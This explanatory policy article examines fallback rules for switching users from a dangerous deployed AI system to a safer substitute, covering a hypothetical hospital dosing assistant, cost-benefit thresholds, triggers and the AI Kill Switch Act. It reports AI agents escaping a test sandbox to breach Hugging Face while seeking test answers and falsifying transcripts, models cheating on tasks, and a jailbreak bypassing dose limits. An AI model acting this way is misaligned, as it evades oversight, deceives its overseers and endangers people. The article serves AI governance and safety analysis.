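# Fallback rules for widely deployed AI systems found to be dangerous

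## What a fallback rule for deployed AI is

A fallback rule, set in advance, moves users from a dangerous AI system to a safer substitute when a stated condition is met. It applies to AI that people already rely on, such as software that screens card payments for fraud or helps a hospital set drug doses. Many people ask why we can't just unplug an AI system when they first hear that it might become dangerous, and fallback rules are an answer to that question.

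In late March 2024, the researcher Aaron Scher proposed a fallback rule in a forum post, *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI Systems*, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Governance* page. He argued that widely deployed AI has no simple off switch by default, and that society may depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would cause great disruption. Under his proposal, which he called "safe fallback", regulators would require companies that provide AI services to prepare in advance to shut down a dangerous AI and switch temporarily to weaker, safer models.

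He cited as a precedent the regulations that require hospitals to have backup power. He saw two differences. A power cut is an accident, whereas people might switch off an AI system on purpose, and it is not obvious what should take over from an AI, a question he mostly left to later research. The second difference weakens the comparison more, because a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, while a weaker model does the same job less well or not at all.

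Scher wrote the post at least partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 had started producing nonsense a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. He thought that was acceptable for a start-up but completely unacceptable for a company that critical services depend on. The episode supports only half of his case. It showed how long a widely used model can malfunction, but the fault was a bug, and nobody had to decide whether to shut down a model that was working but dangerous.

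Scher had spent about fifteen hours on the idea and told readers he was not confident in it. He did not know how it ranked against other priorities in AI governance, and he had no particular plans to keep working on it. That July he joined the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California. He works there on international coordination, according to MIRI's *Aaron Scher* page.

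### How far "just unplug it" goes

The operator of one model on known machines can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or turn off the hardware, so the claim that there is no off switch is too strong if taken literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls these measures a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They work when people notice the danger in time, can trace it to parts they can reach, and can interrupt those parts without creating a worse hazard.

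For AI in daily use, the third condition is often the hardest to meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can safely disable its controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about any AI controlling a process that needs constant adjustment.

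In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice that takes more than a kill switch. Somebody must have the authority to use the switch, on some standard of evidence. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. They found no stop in about eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents that he retained. Where a stop had been possible and nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms, and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions on its own rather than only producing text), it was mostly technical capacity. This split is rough, because judging after the fact whether somebody could have stopped a system takes a good deal of guesswork. But it suggests that better switches alone would leave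 many harmful systems running.

People who have both an off switch and the authority to use it may still not use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back under pressure. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* treats this as a preview of what would happen to anyone who tried to turn off a valuable AI. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Tegan Maharaj expects that people will probably not use off switches at all unless backups exist, because the economic incentives against it are so large.

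### Models, systems and the people in between

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, set during training. A system is a particular setup that uses a model. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the two. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls the distinction somewhat artificial, but it is useful for fallback rules because thousands of systems can use the same model. A dangerous flaw in the model may affect all of them, while a flaw in one system's setup may not affect the others.

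In an invented example, nurses at a hospital use a dosing assistant. The assistant reads a patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs and proposes a dose of a blood thinner, which the nurse accepts or changes. A software firm built the assistant but did not train its model. The firm is a business customer of the model's provider, a large AI company. Each time a nurse asks for a dose, the assistant sends the patient's details to the provider's servers and receives an answer.

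A model that runs this way, on servers its provider controls, is called a hosted model. The provider can slow it, change it or switch it off for every customer at once. The firm could instead have chosen an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. The firm or the hospital would then keep its own copy, and the company that released the model could not shut it down. A fallback rule that relies on the provider therefore covers hosted models far better than open-weight ones.

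The provider has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. Suppose a researcher finds one eight months after the wards start using the assistant. A certain wording in the free-text notes field makes the model ignore the maximum dose. No patient has been harmed. The assistant's other advice is as good as before, and three hundred other hospitals use it.

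### The five parts of the rule

A complete fallback rule settles five things before a day like that one:

- the trigger, which is the event, measurement or official finding that brings the rule into force;
- the decision-maker, who establishes that the trigger has occurred and has the authority to act;
- the measure, which may be a shutdown or something milder;
- the substitute, which does the work once the dangerous system is off;
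- restoration, meaning the return of the system to use and the conditions for it.

In the hospital's case, a trigger worded as "if the model is unsafe" would leave the provider, the firm and the hospital arguing while nurses kept giving doses. A usable trigger might be that the provider's staff reproduce the jailbreak and get an overdose for more than one in a hundred test patients. That figure is arbitrary and somebody will object to it, but they can do so months before a ward needs an answer.

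Choosing who decides is hard because knowledge and control are split between different parties. The hospital's chief pharmacist knows the wards but cannot examine the model. The provider can test it, but has never seen the wards. For this reason, Perez separates the power to stop a system from the question of whose knowledge counts. The rule might let a duty officer at the provider withdraw the model from every dosing product, and let the pharmacist turn off the assistant in that one hospital without asking anyone.

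The measure should be proportionate to the fault, and blocking the notes field might be enough here. Measures short of a shutdown are already used to some extent in ordinary business. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out four procedures that a platform for hosted models should document: limiting the rate at which customers can use a model, suspending one customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. Four vendors have some of these procedures, but much of what they document is planned retirement. OpenAI, for example, announces the end of a model by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to move. This helps a hospital that is replacing software over several months, but does very little for one that has to stop using a model immediately.

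The hospital's substitute could be an older model, a simple calculator with the dose limits built in, or pharmacists working by hand. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with how firms keep services running when an AI component fails, argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Its main example is human backup, which counts only if people staff it, still know how to do the work, and practice it often enough. A plan for pharmacists to calculate doses would not meet that standard if the hospital had since cut its night pharmacists. The forum post *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* warns that clinicians could lose their manual skills in hospitals that already use AI to triage alarms and flag abnormal results, so that an outage would slow them down when speed matters most.

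Lawmakers have neglected restoration more than any other part of a fallback rule. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. For the dosing assistant, the rule might require the provider to fix the model, an outside tester to rerun the test patients, and the hospital to try it on one ward for a week. Without such conditions, the model is likely to come back whenever commercial pressure is strong enough, or to stay off long after the provider has fixed it, while nurses make the errors that the assistant used to catch.

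### Neighboring measures

Several other measures resemble a fallback rule, and the same hospital shows where they part from it.

Under a rule requiring approval before release, an examiner would have reviewed the assistant, or the model inside it, before any patient used it. But an examiner can catch only what tests reveal at the time, and the jailbreak came to light eight months later. Approval and a fallback rule can work together, since an approving body could require a tested fallback as a condition of release. In the United States, however, a June 2026 executive order on frontier models (the most capable ones) expressly declined to authorize mandatory preclearance, as Perez notes. Without preclearance, safety depends more on what happens after release.

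A bare shutdown power lets an official or a company turn the model off. It establishes who decides and what they can do, and possibly what triggers the decision, but it provides no substitute for the model. A nurse who opens the assistant to look up a dose just gets an error message. The EU AI Act goes a little further by requiring that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, so that the system halts "in a safe state". Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify what a safe state is or who may press the button. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, after a US export-control order, was an improvised shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress the following month, would create a standing shutdown power.

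A product recall also happens after release, but it involves physical products. A manufacturer that recalls a faulty infusion pump has to find each pump and repair or replace it, and hospitals send theirs back over days or weeks. The provider of a hosted model makes a change on its servers that affects every ward within minutes. This is much faster, but it also means that all three hundred hospitals lose the assistant at the same time and none can borrow a working one from a neighbor.

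A software rollback returns a service to an earlier version of the same system. Engineers do this routinely after a bad update, and a fallback rule may well prescribe it, with the earlier version as the substitute. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and a jailbreak that works on this month's model may also work on last month's. The earlier version must also still be available and work with the firm's software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes this a design constraint by requiring that a deployment not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If the software firm had rebuilt the assistant around features that only the newest model has, it would have violated that constraint, perhaps without anyone noticing until the night of the jailbreak.

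Of these measures, a pause on development is the least like a fallback rule, although people who worry about dangerous AI often discuss the two together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need in order to stop the advance of AI capabilities worldwide, including ways to track AI chips, monitor data centers and shut down chip factories. A halt on training would prevent new models but would not affect the dosing assistant a hospital already uses. Barnett and colleagues allow that governments might also have to restrict the running of models that companies have already trained. They treat emergency shutdown separately, with the example of a data center where a rogue AI is operating. If the hospital's model ran in that data center, the nurses would lose it too, and they would need their calculator or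 their pharmacists as urgently as if the model itself had been found dangerous.

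## The argument for arranging a fallback in advance

A hospital that loses its dosing assistant needs a substitute, whatever the reason for the loss. It doesn't follow that a law should make anyone prepare one. Scher's argument for such a law has four premises:

1. AI systems do high-stakes work on a large scale.
2. Stopping them suddenly is costly.
3. Stopping them sometimes prevents a far larger harm.
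4. The companies that provide them would bear little of that harm, so they will prepare too little.

There is plenty of evidence that people use AI for high-stakes work, but less about what they lose when it stops. The idea that a shutdown could avert a catastrophe still rests on scenarios and comparisons with other industries.

### How much depends on deployed AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports that 71 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. The survey counted any predictive model built into a hospital's electronic records or launched from them. It did not measure how much hospitals depended on these models, so a hospital whose only model predicts missed appointments counts the same as one whose model warns nurses that a patient is getting worse.

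The US military is a better example of dependence, because it tried to remove a model its staff were already using. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the military had six months to phase Claude out. The dispute was over Anthropic's terms of use, not a fault in the model. Anthropic wanted exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not let a vendor restrict the lawful use of a critical capability.

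Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Two weeks into the phase-out, staff were doing some data queries by hand in Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the phase-out. Some of the people interviewed were anonymous and openly preferred Claude, so they may have overstated the trouble, but certification takes a long time regardless of their preference.

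### What outages have cost

Most AI outages last hours rather than months, and their measured effects are smaller. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer traders than usual released new trading programs, and releases rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running traded as before. They act within milliseconds, too fast to wait several seconds for a hosted model to respond, so the traders depended on AI only to write their software.

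*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock investors also traded less when ChatGPT was down. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent during eight major outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. The effect was measurable but did not amount to an emergency.

Some people seem to lose very little when an AI system becomes unavailable. *Beyond Code* (2025) reviews a study which found no significant change in the output of Italian software developers when Italy's ban cut off ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced developers did better. But the study covered a short period when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so it is weak evidence about dependence in 2026. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace during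 outages, presumably because they had learned from it.

Heavy users of language models fare worse than others when they lose access. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten workers and students in South Korea were asked to go without language models for four working days. They put off some tasks and dropped others, accepted lower standards in their writing, and often misjudged how long their work would take. One admitted to being "a developer who can't even catch a bug". They also said that they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. The researchers had chosen people who used the models often and depended on them, so the typical office worker would probably cope better.

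None of these studies covers a service in which an hour's delay can injure someone. For ordinary office work, a shutdown of a few hours looks tolerable, and a legal duty to prepare for it would be hard to justify. Scher accepted this for uses such as tutoring students. The harm becomes serious when the loss lasts for months, as at the Pentagon, or when the work can't wait.

Signing up with a second provider gives customers some protection, but two providers may be less independent than their customers think. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and some Gemini users also reported problems, according to Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* traced Grok's outage of more than three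 hours to a failure at a Memphis data center that also affected other companies using its computing power.

Many organizations don't know how they would stop an AI system themselves. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12 percent had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI that their organization tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

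### When switching is worth the cost

No one yet knows from experience whether a timely shutdown would prevent a catastrophe. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses invented scenarios to argue for arranging a fallback in advance. In one of them, a company has sold access to a powerful model for six months when the weights of a rival's model leak. People use the leaked model to write prompts that get past the company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company cuts off everyone's access and helps its safety-critical customers move to weaker systems or to human operators.

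The scenario is plausible enough to plan for, but nobody can say how likely it is. If a provider waits until it is certain that a model is dangerous, it will act too late, but it can't keep any model running if it reacts to every possible danger. A simple calculation shows how certain it needs to be before it acts.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if the system stays on, and r the chance if the substitute runs instead. H is the harm from a catastrophe, and C is the harm from a full outage. The substitute preserves a share s of the service, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). All of these refer to the same period, such as the two weeks an investigation takes.

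Leaving the system on has an expected cost of pH. Switching has an expected cost of rH, plus the value of the service that users lose, (1 − s)C. Switching is therefore worthwhile when

(p − r)H > (1 − s)C.

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, a full outage would cost $200 million, and the substitute is completely safe (r = 0). If the substitute preserves none of the service, as in a bare shutdown, switching is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2 percent. If it preserves nine-tenths of the service, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent, so the provider can act on evidence ten times weaker.

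This argument holds only if the substitute is safer than the system it replaces. If a jailbreak works equally well on both, then r = p, the left side of the inequality is zero, and users lose part of the service with no gain in safety. The table gives the expected losses for two values of p, using the same invented figures.

| Choice | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | $100 million | $1 billion |
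| Shut it down with no substitute | $200 million | $200 million |
| Switch to a safe substitute (r = 0, s = 0.9) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Switch to a substitute with nearly the same flaw (r = 0.9p, s = 0.9) | $110 million | $920 million |

When p is 0.1 percent, switching to the flawed substitute is worse than leaving the system on. When p is 1 percent, switching is better than leaving the system on, but a bare shutdown would be far better still. The inequality compares switching only with leaving the system on. To be better than a bare shutdown, a substitute must also satisfy rH < sC, which in this example means r must be below 0.18 percent.

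On these figures, having the safe substitute ready saves $180 million each time someone would otherwise have shut the system down completely. If that happened once in ten years, it would be worth spending up to $18 million a year to build and maintain the substitute.

The result depends heavily on p, the number people know least about. With the safe substitute, the calculation favors switching if p is estimated at 0.1 percent but not at 0.01 percent. Adding everything up in dollars also hides who is harmed, since a patient who dies because of an outage gains nothing from a catastrophe averted elsewhere.

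One objection to easy switching is that it leads to more false alarms. That is true, but some false alarms are worth accepting. A threshold of 0.02 percent means acting on a one-in-5,000 chance, so nearly all switches made close to it will prove needless. At $20 million each, they are still worth making if H really is $100 billion. But this calculation treats each switch as a separate event, and a false alarm does more harm than the outage alone because it changes how people respond to later alarms. Operators who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, as O'Brien and colleagues warn, and customers who have lost their service three times for nothing will press for a higher threshold.

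Fallbacks might also encourage people to rely on AI more. A hospital with a tested fallback may give AI work it would otherwise have kept for staff. If this made a full outage ten times as expensive, at $2 billion, the threshold with the safe substitute would be back at 0.2 percent, and the fallback would not have increased readiness to act. The hospital would still have benefited from using more AI in the meantime. But O'Brien and colleagues think that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it could be safer to limit the use of AI in the first place than to count on a fallback.

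### Why providers would prepare too little

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that the companies that build AI have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, however large the damage. But it immediately bears much of the cost of an outage.

Suppose the provider in the example would bear 1 percent of the harm from a catastrophe and half the cost of an outage. With the safe substitute ready, society gains from switching once p exceeds 0.02 percent, but the provider gains only above 1 percent. Without a substitute, the provider's threshold rises to 10 percent. These shares are invented too, but the threshold will be too high whenever the provider bears a larger share of the outage than of the catastrophe.

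O'Brien and colleagues describe the commercial pressures against withdrawing a model. When a provider pulls a model, its customers' products may break, and the customers may blame the provider or move to a rival. They may also have legal claims if their contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal. If the rival has a similar model and is less cautious, the careful company loses business and the danger remains. Open-weight models may soon reach the same capabilities, which makes withdrawal look even less worthwhile.

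They expect these pressures to grow as more people use the models for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, whereas a company withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products would have much more to lose.

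Providers have some reason to prepare backups even if AI poses no danger, because ordinary outages cost them money. But backups designed for outages often don't help when the model itself is dangerous. A second data center running the same model protects well against a network failure but offers no protection against a flaw in the model, because the backup has the same flaw. Some companies also take care before release, and staff at leading ones have described delaying models to finish safety evaluations, although O'Brien and colleagues also cite evidence of companies rushing products to market.

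### Whether the law should require it

Lawmakers could strengthen weak incentives without requiring fallbacks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for developers of frontier AI. They would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care, as people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals already do. This would raise the provider's share of H and let the provider, which knows its systems best, choose its own precautions. But liability works poorly for the largest harms. A company facing $100 billion of claims may go bankrupt, and it knows this when it decides how much to spend on precautions. For harms of that size, a direct duty to prepare is more likely to work.

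Which company has the duty also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* analyzes an economic model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use. It finds that weak safety rules can backfire if they apply only to the second company. The analysis covers investment in safety generally, not fallbacks, but it is a reason not to put the whole duty on the software firm that built the hospital's assistant. O'Brien and colleagues propose that providers and customers plan fallbacks together and write the requirement into their contracts, though they concede that some customers would still build inadequate fallbacks.

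Under a voluntary scheme, careful firms would pay for fallbacks while their competitors saved the money. A law requiring all firms to arrange fallbacks would remove most of this disadvantage, although it wouldn't reach companies outside its jurisdiction. A careful firm may still lose customers if it switches to its fallback and its rivals don't. To reduce that loss, O'Brien and colleagues suggest something like the protection and indemnity clubs through which shipowners share large losses. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would cover some of a member's losses when it had to pull a model. The club would need strict rules to keep out companies that wanted the payout without taking precautions.

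Scher himself raised a different worry, that the worst danger may come before wide deployment. If AI capabilities advance much faster than businesses adopt them, the most dangerous model may be one that only its developer is running, and moving customers to an older model would do nothing about it. This narrows the argument for fallbacks a good deal for anyone who expects progress to go that way, but fallbacks would still make it easier to shut down the data center where such a model was running.

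### Deciding before the crisis

A provider can more easily agree to a threshold for using a fallback before anything has gone wrong, when no particular contract is at stake, than during an incident. If it instead decides each case as it arises, its staff will know facts that nobody writing a rule a year earlier could know. But they will have to weigh certain, immediate losses against a catastrophe that is only possible, while customers and shareholders urge them to wait.

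Even a direct order may not get people to stop using a system they depend on. At the Pentagon, some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to automate their work, Air Force Times reported. A chief information officer at a federal agency planned to delay the phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. And if a replacement needs a year of certification, no one can have it ready the same day, however good their judgment.

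Some failures also happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a similar problem in which a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. When too many customers mark their answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. By five in the morning the security team has concluded there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down without further authorization.

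A rule made in advance does worse in situations its authors did not foresee. On July 23, 2026, a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services. According to OpenAI (2026), the services had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic disrupted them again. The whole outage lasted nearly seven hours. An engineer watching the recovery might well have left those defenses off.

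Fixed rules can also fail in subtler ways. An automatic response may alert an attacker whom investigators would rather watch for a while. A rule that keeps the model on for a list of trusted customers would be sensible in most emergencies, but in the rabies scenario the company decides against doing this because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues would automate the response where the threshold is clear and speed matters, and let people act even when no threshold has been met. They suggest penalties for cases in which managers would rather ignore a threshold. It makes sense to be stricter about staff doing less than the rule requires than about their doing more. Doing more usually risks an unnecessary outage, whereas allowing less brings back the commercial pressure that the rule was supposed to resist. A company that wants to keep its system running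 after a trigger should therefore at least have to persuade someone who doesn't work for it.

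## What should count as finding a system dangerous

A threshold agreed in advance is useful only if people can tell when a system has crossed it. In the hospital example, the trigger was a weakness in the model's safeguards, a jailbreak that the provider's staff could reproduce on more than one in a hundred test patients. The trigger could instead be harm to a patient, the model's behavior, or the result of a test of its capabilities. These triggers differ in how early they take effect and how often they produce false alarms.

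### Four kinds of trigger

Of the possible triggers, harm comes last. When a patient dies, the death itself is not in doubt, so most mistakes are about the cause. The assistant may have proposed a fatal dose, or a nurse may have mistyped the patient's weight. Harm works acceptably as a trigger for faults that injure a few people at a time, because acting on the first cases protects people later, but it is little use against a catastrophe that happens only once.

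Behavior such as evading a shutdown or hiding from a monitor can appear before anyone gets hurt, but people have to interpret it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that deception is hard to define, especially if the definition depends on what an AI agent intended. Mild forms are also common. They cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A rule that counted every case like this as dangerous would trigger the fallback almost constantly.

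A measured capability can trigger action earliest, even before release. In early September 2026, OpenAI rated its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its own Preparedness Framework, the first model to reach that level, according to the cybersecurity newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). During testing, the model had found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. An accurate capability test can still be a poor guide to whether anyone will be harmed, because the same skill helps defenders and safeguards may keep attackers from using it. For a model already in use, capability matters most when someone discovers an ability that pre-release tests missed.

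A weakness in safeguards can also come to light before it causes harm if a friendly researcher finds it first, and testers can usually confirm it by reproducing it. But there are many such weaknesses, and Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak were enough to count a system as dangerous, no model would stay in service, so this trigger needs some measure of severity.

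Early triggers produce more false alarms. Serious danger is also rare, which raises the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that in any given week there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a deployed model has become seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90 percent of such cases and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary weeks. It would raise a false alarm about once every two years, and about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false.

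Even so, an alarm raises the chance that a model is seriously dangerous from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. If one dangerous model in ten would cause a catastrophe when left on, the chance of catastrophe after an alarm is 0.8 percent. That is well above both thresholds in the earlier example (0.02 percent for switching to a safe substitute, 0.2 percent for a bare shutdown), so the alarm would be worth acting on even though it is probably false.

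With a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 89 percent of the alarms raised by both tests would be genuine. But requiring both tests to raise an alarm would miss 19 percent of dangerous cases, compared with 10 percent for one test alone. Tests of the same model are also seldom fully independent.

### Automatic triggers and official findings

Stock exchanges have the best-known automatic triggers. In the United States, market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day, according to *Circuit Breaker*, a page for traders. The exchanges halted trading this way on March 9, 2020, according to JD Supra. The Securities and Exchange Commission made the rules permanent in March 2022, in an order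 on the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* rule.

Market circuit breakers halt trading without anyone having to decide whether the market's fall is justified. A Federal Register (2011) notice describes them as a "speed bump" that gives traders time to take in what has happened, without preventing prices from settling at a new level. The method works because everyone can see the index, and because a short halt that ends by itself does limited damage if it was unnecessary.

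No index measures how dangerous an AI model is, though some narrow faults have a usable substitute. The firm behind the dosing assistant could count how often nurses reject a proposed dose, and switch the wards to the calculator if that rate tripled in a day. This would catch a sudden fault but not a jailbreak that nobody had used yet. It would also let an attacker force the hospital onto its weaker system by feeding the assistant bad inputs until nurses rejected enough doses.

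Automatic thresholds need updating too. In 1998, the New York Stock Exchange was halting trading whenever the Dow Jones average fell 350 points. Regulators worried that this stopped trading too quickly and might cause panic selling, and the new thresholds started at about 900 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*. Fixed numbers in AI laws will probably become outdated in the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI expects that more efficient training will produce models that fall below that threshold but outperform today's best.

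An official finding is slower than an automatic trigger, and the official may lack technical knowledge or give in to pressure, but a person can weigh evidence that no formula anticipated. It seems sensible to use automatic triggers for brief measures that are easy to undo, and to require an official finding for a withdrawal that may last weeks.

### From the forum post to the Kill Switch Act

Scher's forum post lists four threats that might trigger a fallback:

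- misaligned AI systems coordinating to take over or to copy themselves off their servers;
- a jailbreak or backdoor (a hidden way in) that spreads widely and causes major failures;
- a bug, with no malice behind it, that badly damages a model's performance;
- people using AI to do harm that is hard to trace and block, such as a cyberattack.

Scher set no thresholds. In his worked example, OpenAI acts on "credible reports" that copies of a model are colluding to launch a cyberattack, so he would not wait for the attack. He was less strict about jailbreaks. The hospital's jailbreak, which a researcher found and nobody exploited, would not qualify because it has caused no major failures.

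The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Any of the following counts, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
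- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires harm. The others cover the system's behavior, so the government could act fairly early. A dangerous capability or a jailbreak does not count by itself. Under a separate provision, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, but an emergency order requires an actual incident.

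Loss of control is the broadest category. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. Read literally, it also covers a coding assistant that fakes a result to finish a customer's job. Officials would have to screen out such cases with little guidance beyond the requirement that any action be proportionate. The sabotage clause also doesn't specify who does the sabotaging, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might trigger it.

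The bill would require the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but not the list of incidents. For California's law, LawAI recommends letting the state's emergency services office add new categories by regulation, because nobody can predict which capabilities will matter next.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

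The agents reached internal data and credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or service.

OpenAI did not detect the activity behind the breach until July 19, although there had been earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff traced to the agents in the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken over a service in the research environment. They took it offline, made repairs, and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

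The episode is a reason to write down behavior triggers in advance. A rule against resuming tests until someone had explained the takeover might have prevented the breach. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the staff who read the June alert could not know which of their alerts would matter.

The breach also exposed a gap in the Kill Switch Act. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The sponsors cited the intrusion when they announced the bill on July 23, but their definition may not cover it. The agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, and some falsified their transcripts, which could count as concealment, although all of this began in a structured test.

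TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the breach may not qualify under the bill. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the bill would not cover it at all, which is too confident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were working on its test throughout.

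A good reason to exclude tests is that companies would have a reason to test less if every misbehavior they provoked in the laboratory became a covered incident. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which in its deception category applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion arguably would not exempt the breach, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not trying to elicit deception. Congress could also end the exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test.

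Whether customers should have moved to a fallback is a separate question. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, while the tests were still running. It argues that the tested models lacked the safeguards in its products, and that those safeguards would have detected the activity. This is plausible, but OpenAI had a strong interest in believing it. For a critical service, a better trigger for the fallback would be an outside tester reproducing the behavior in the version customers use, with a few days to complete the test.

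### Incident definitions in Europe and California

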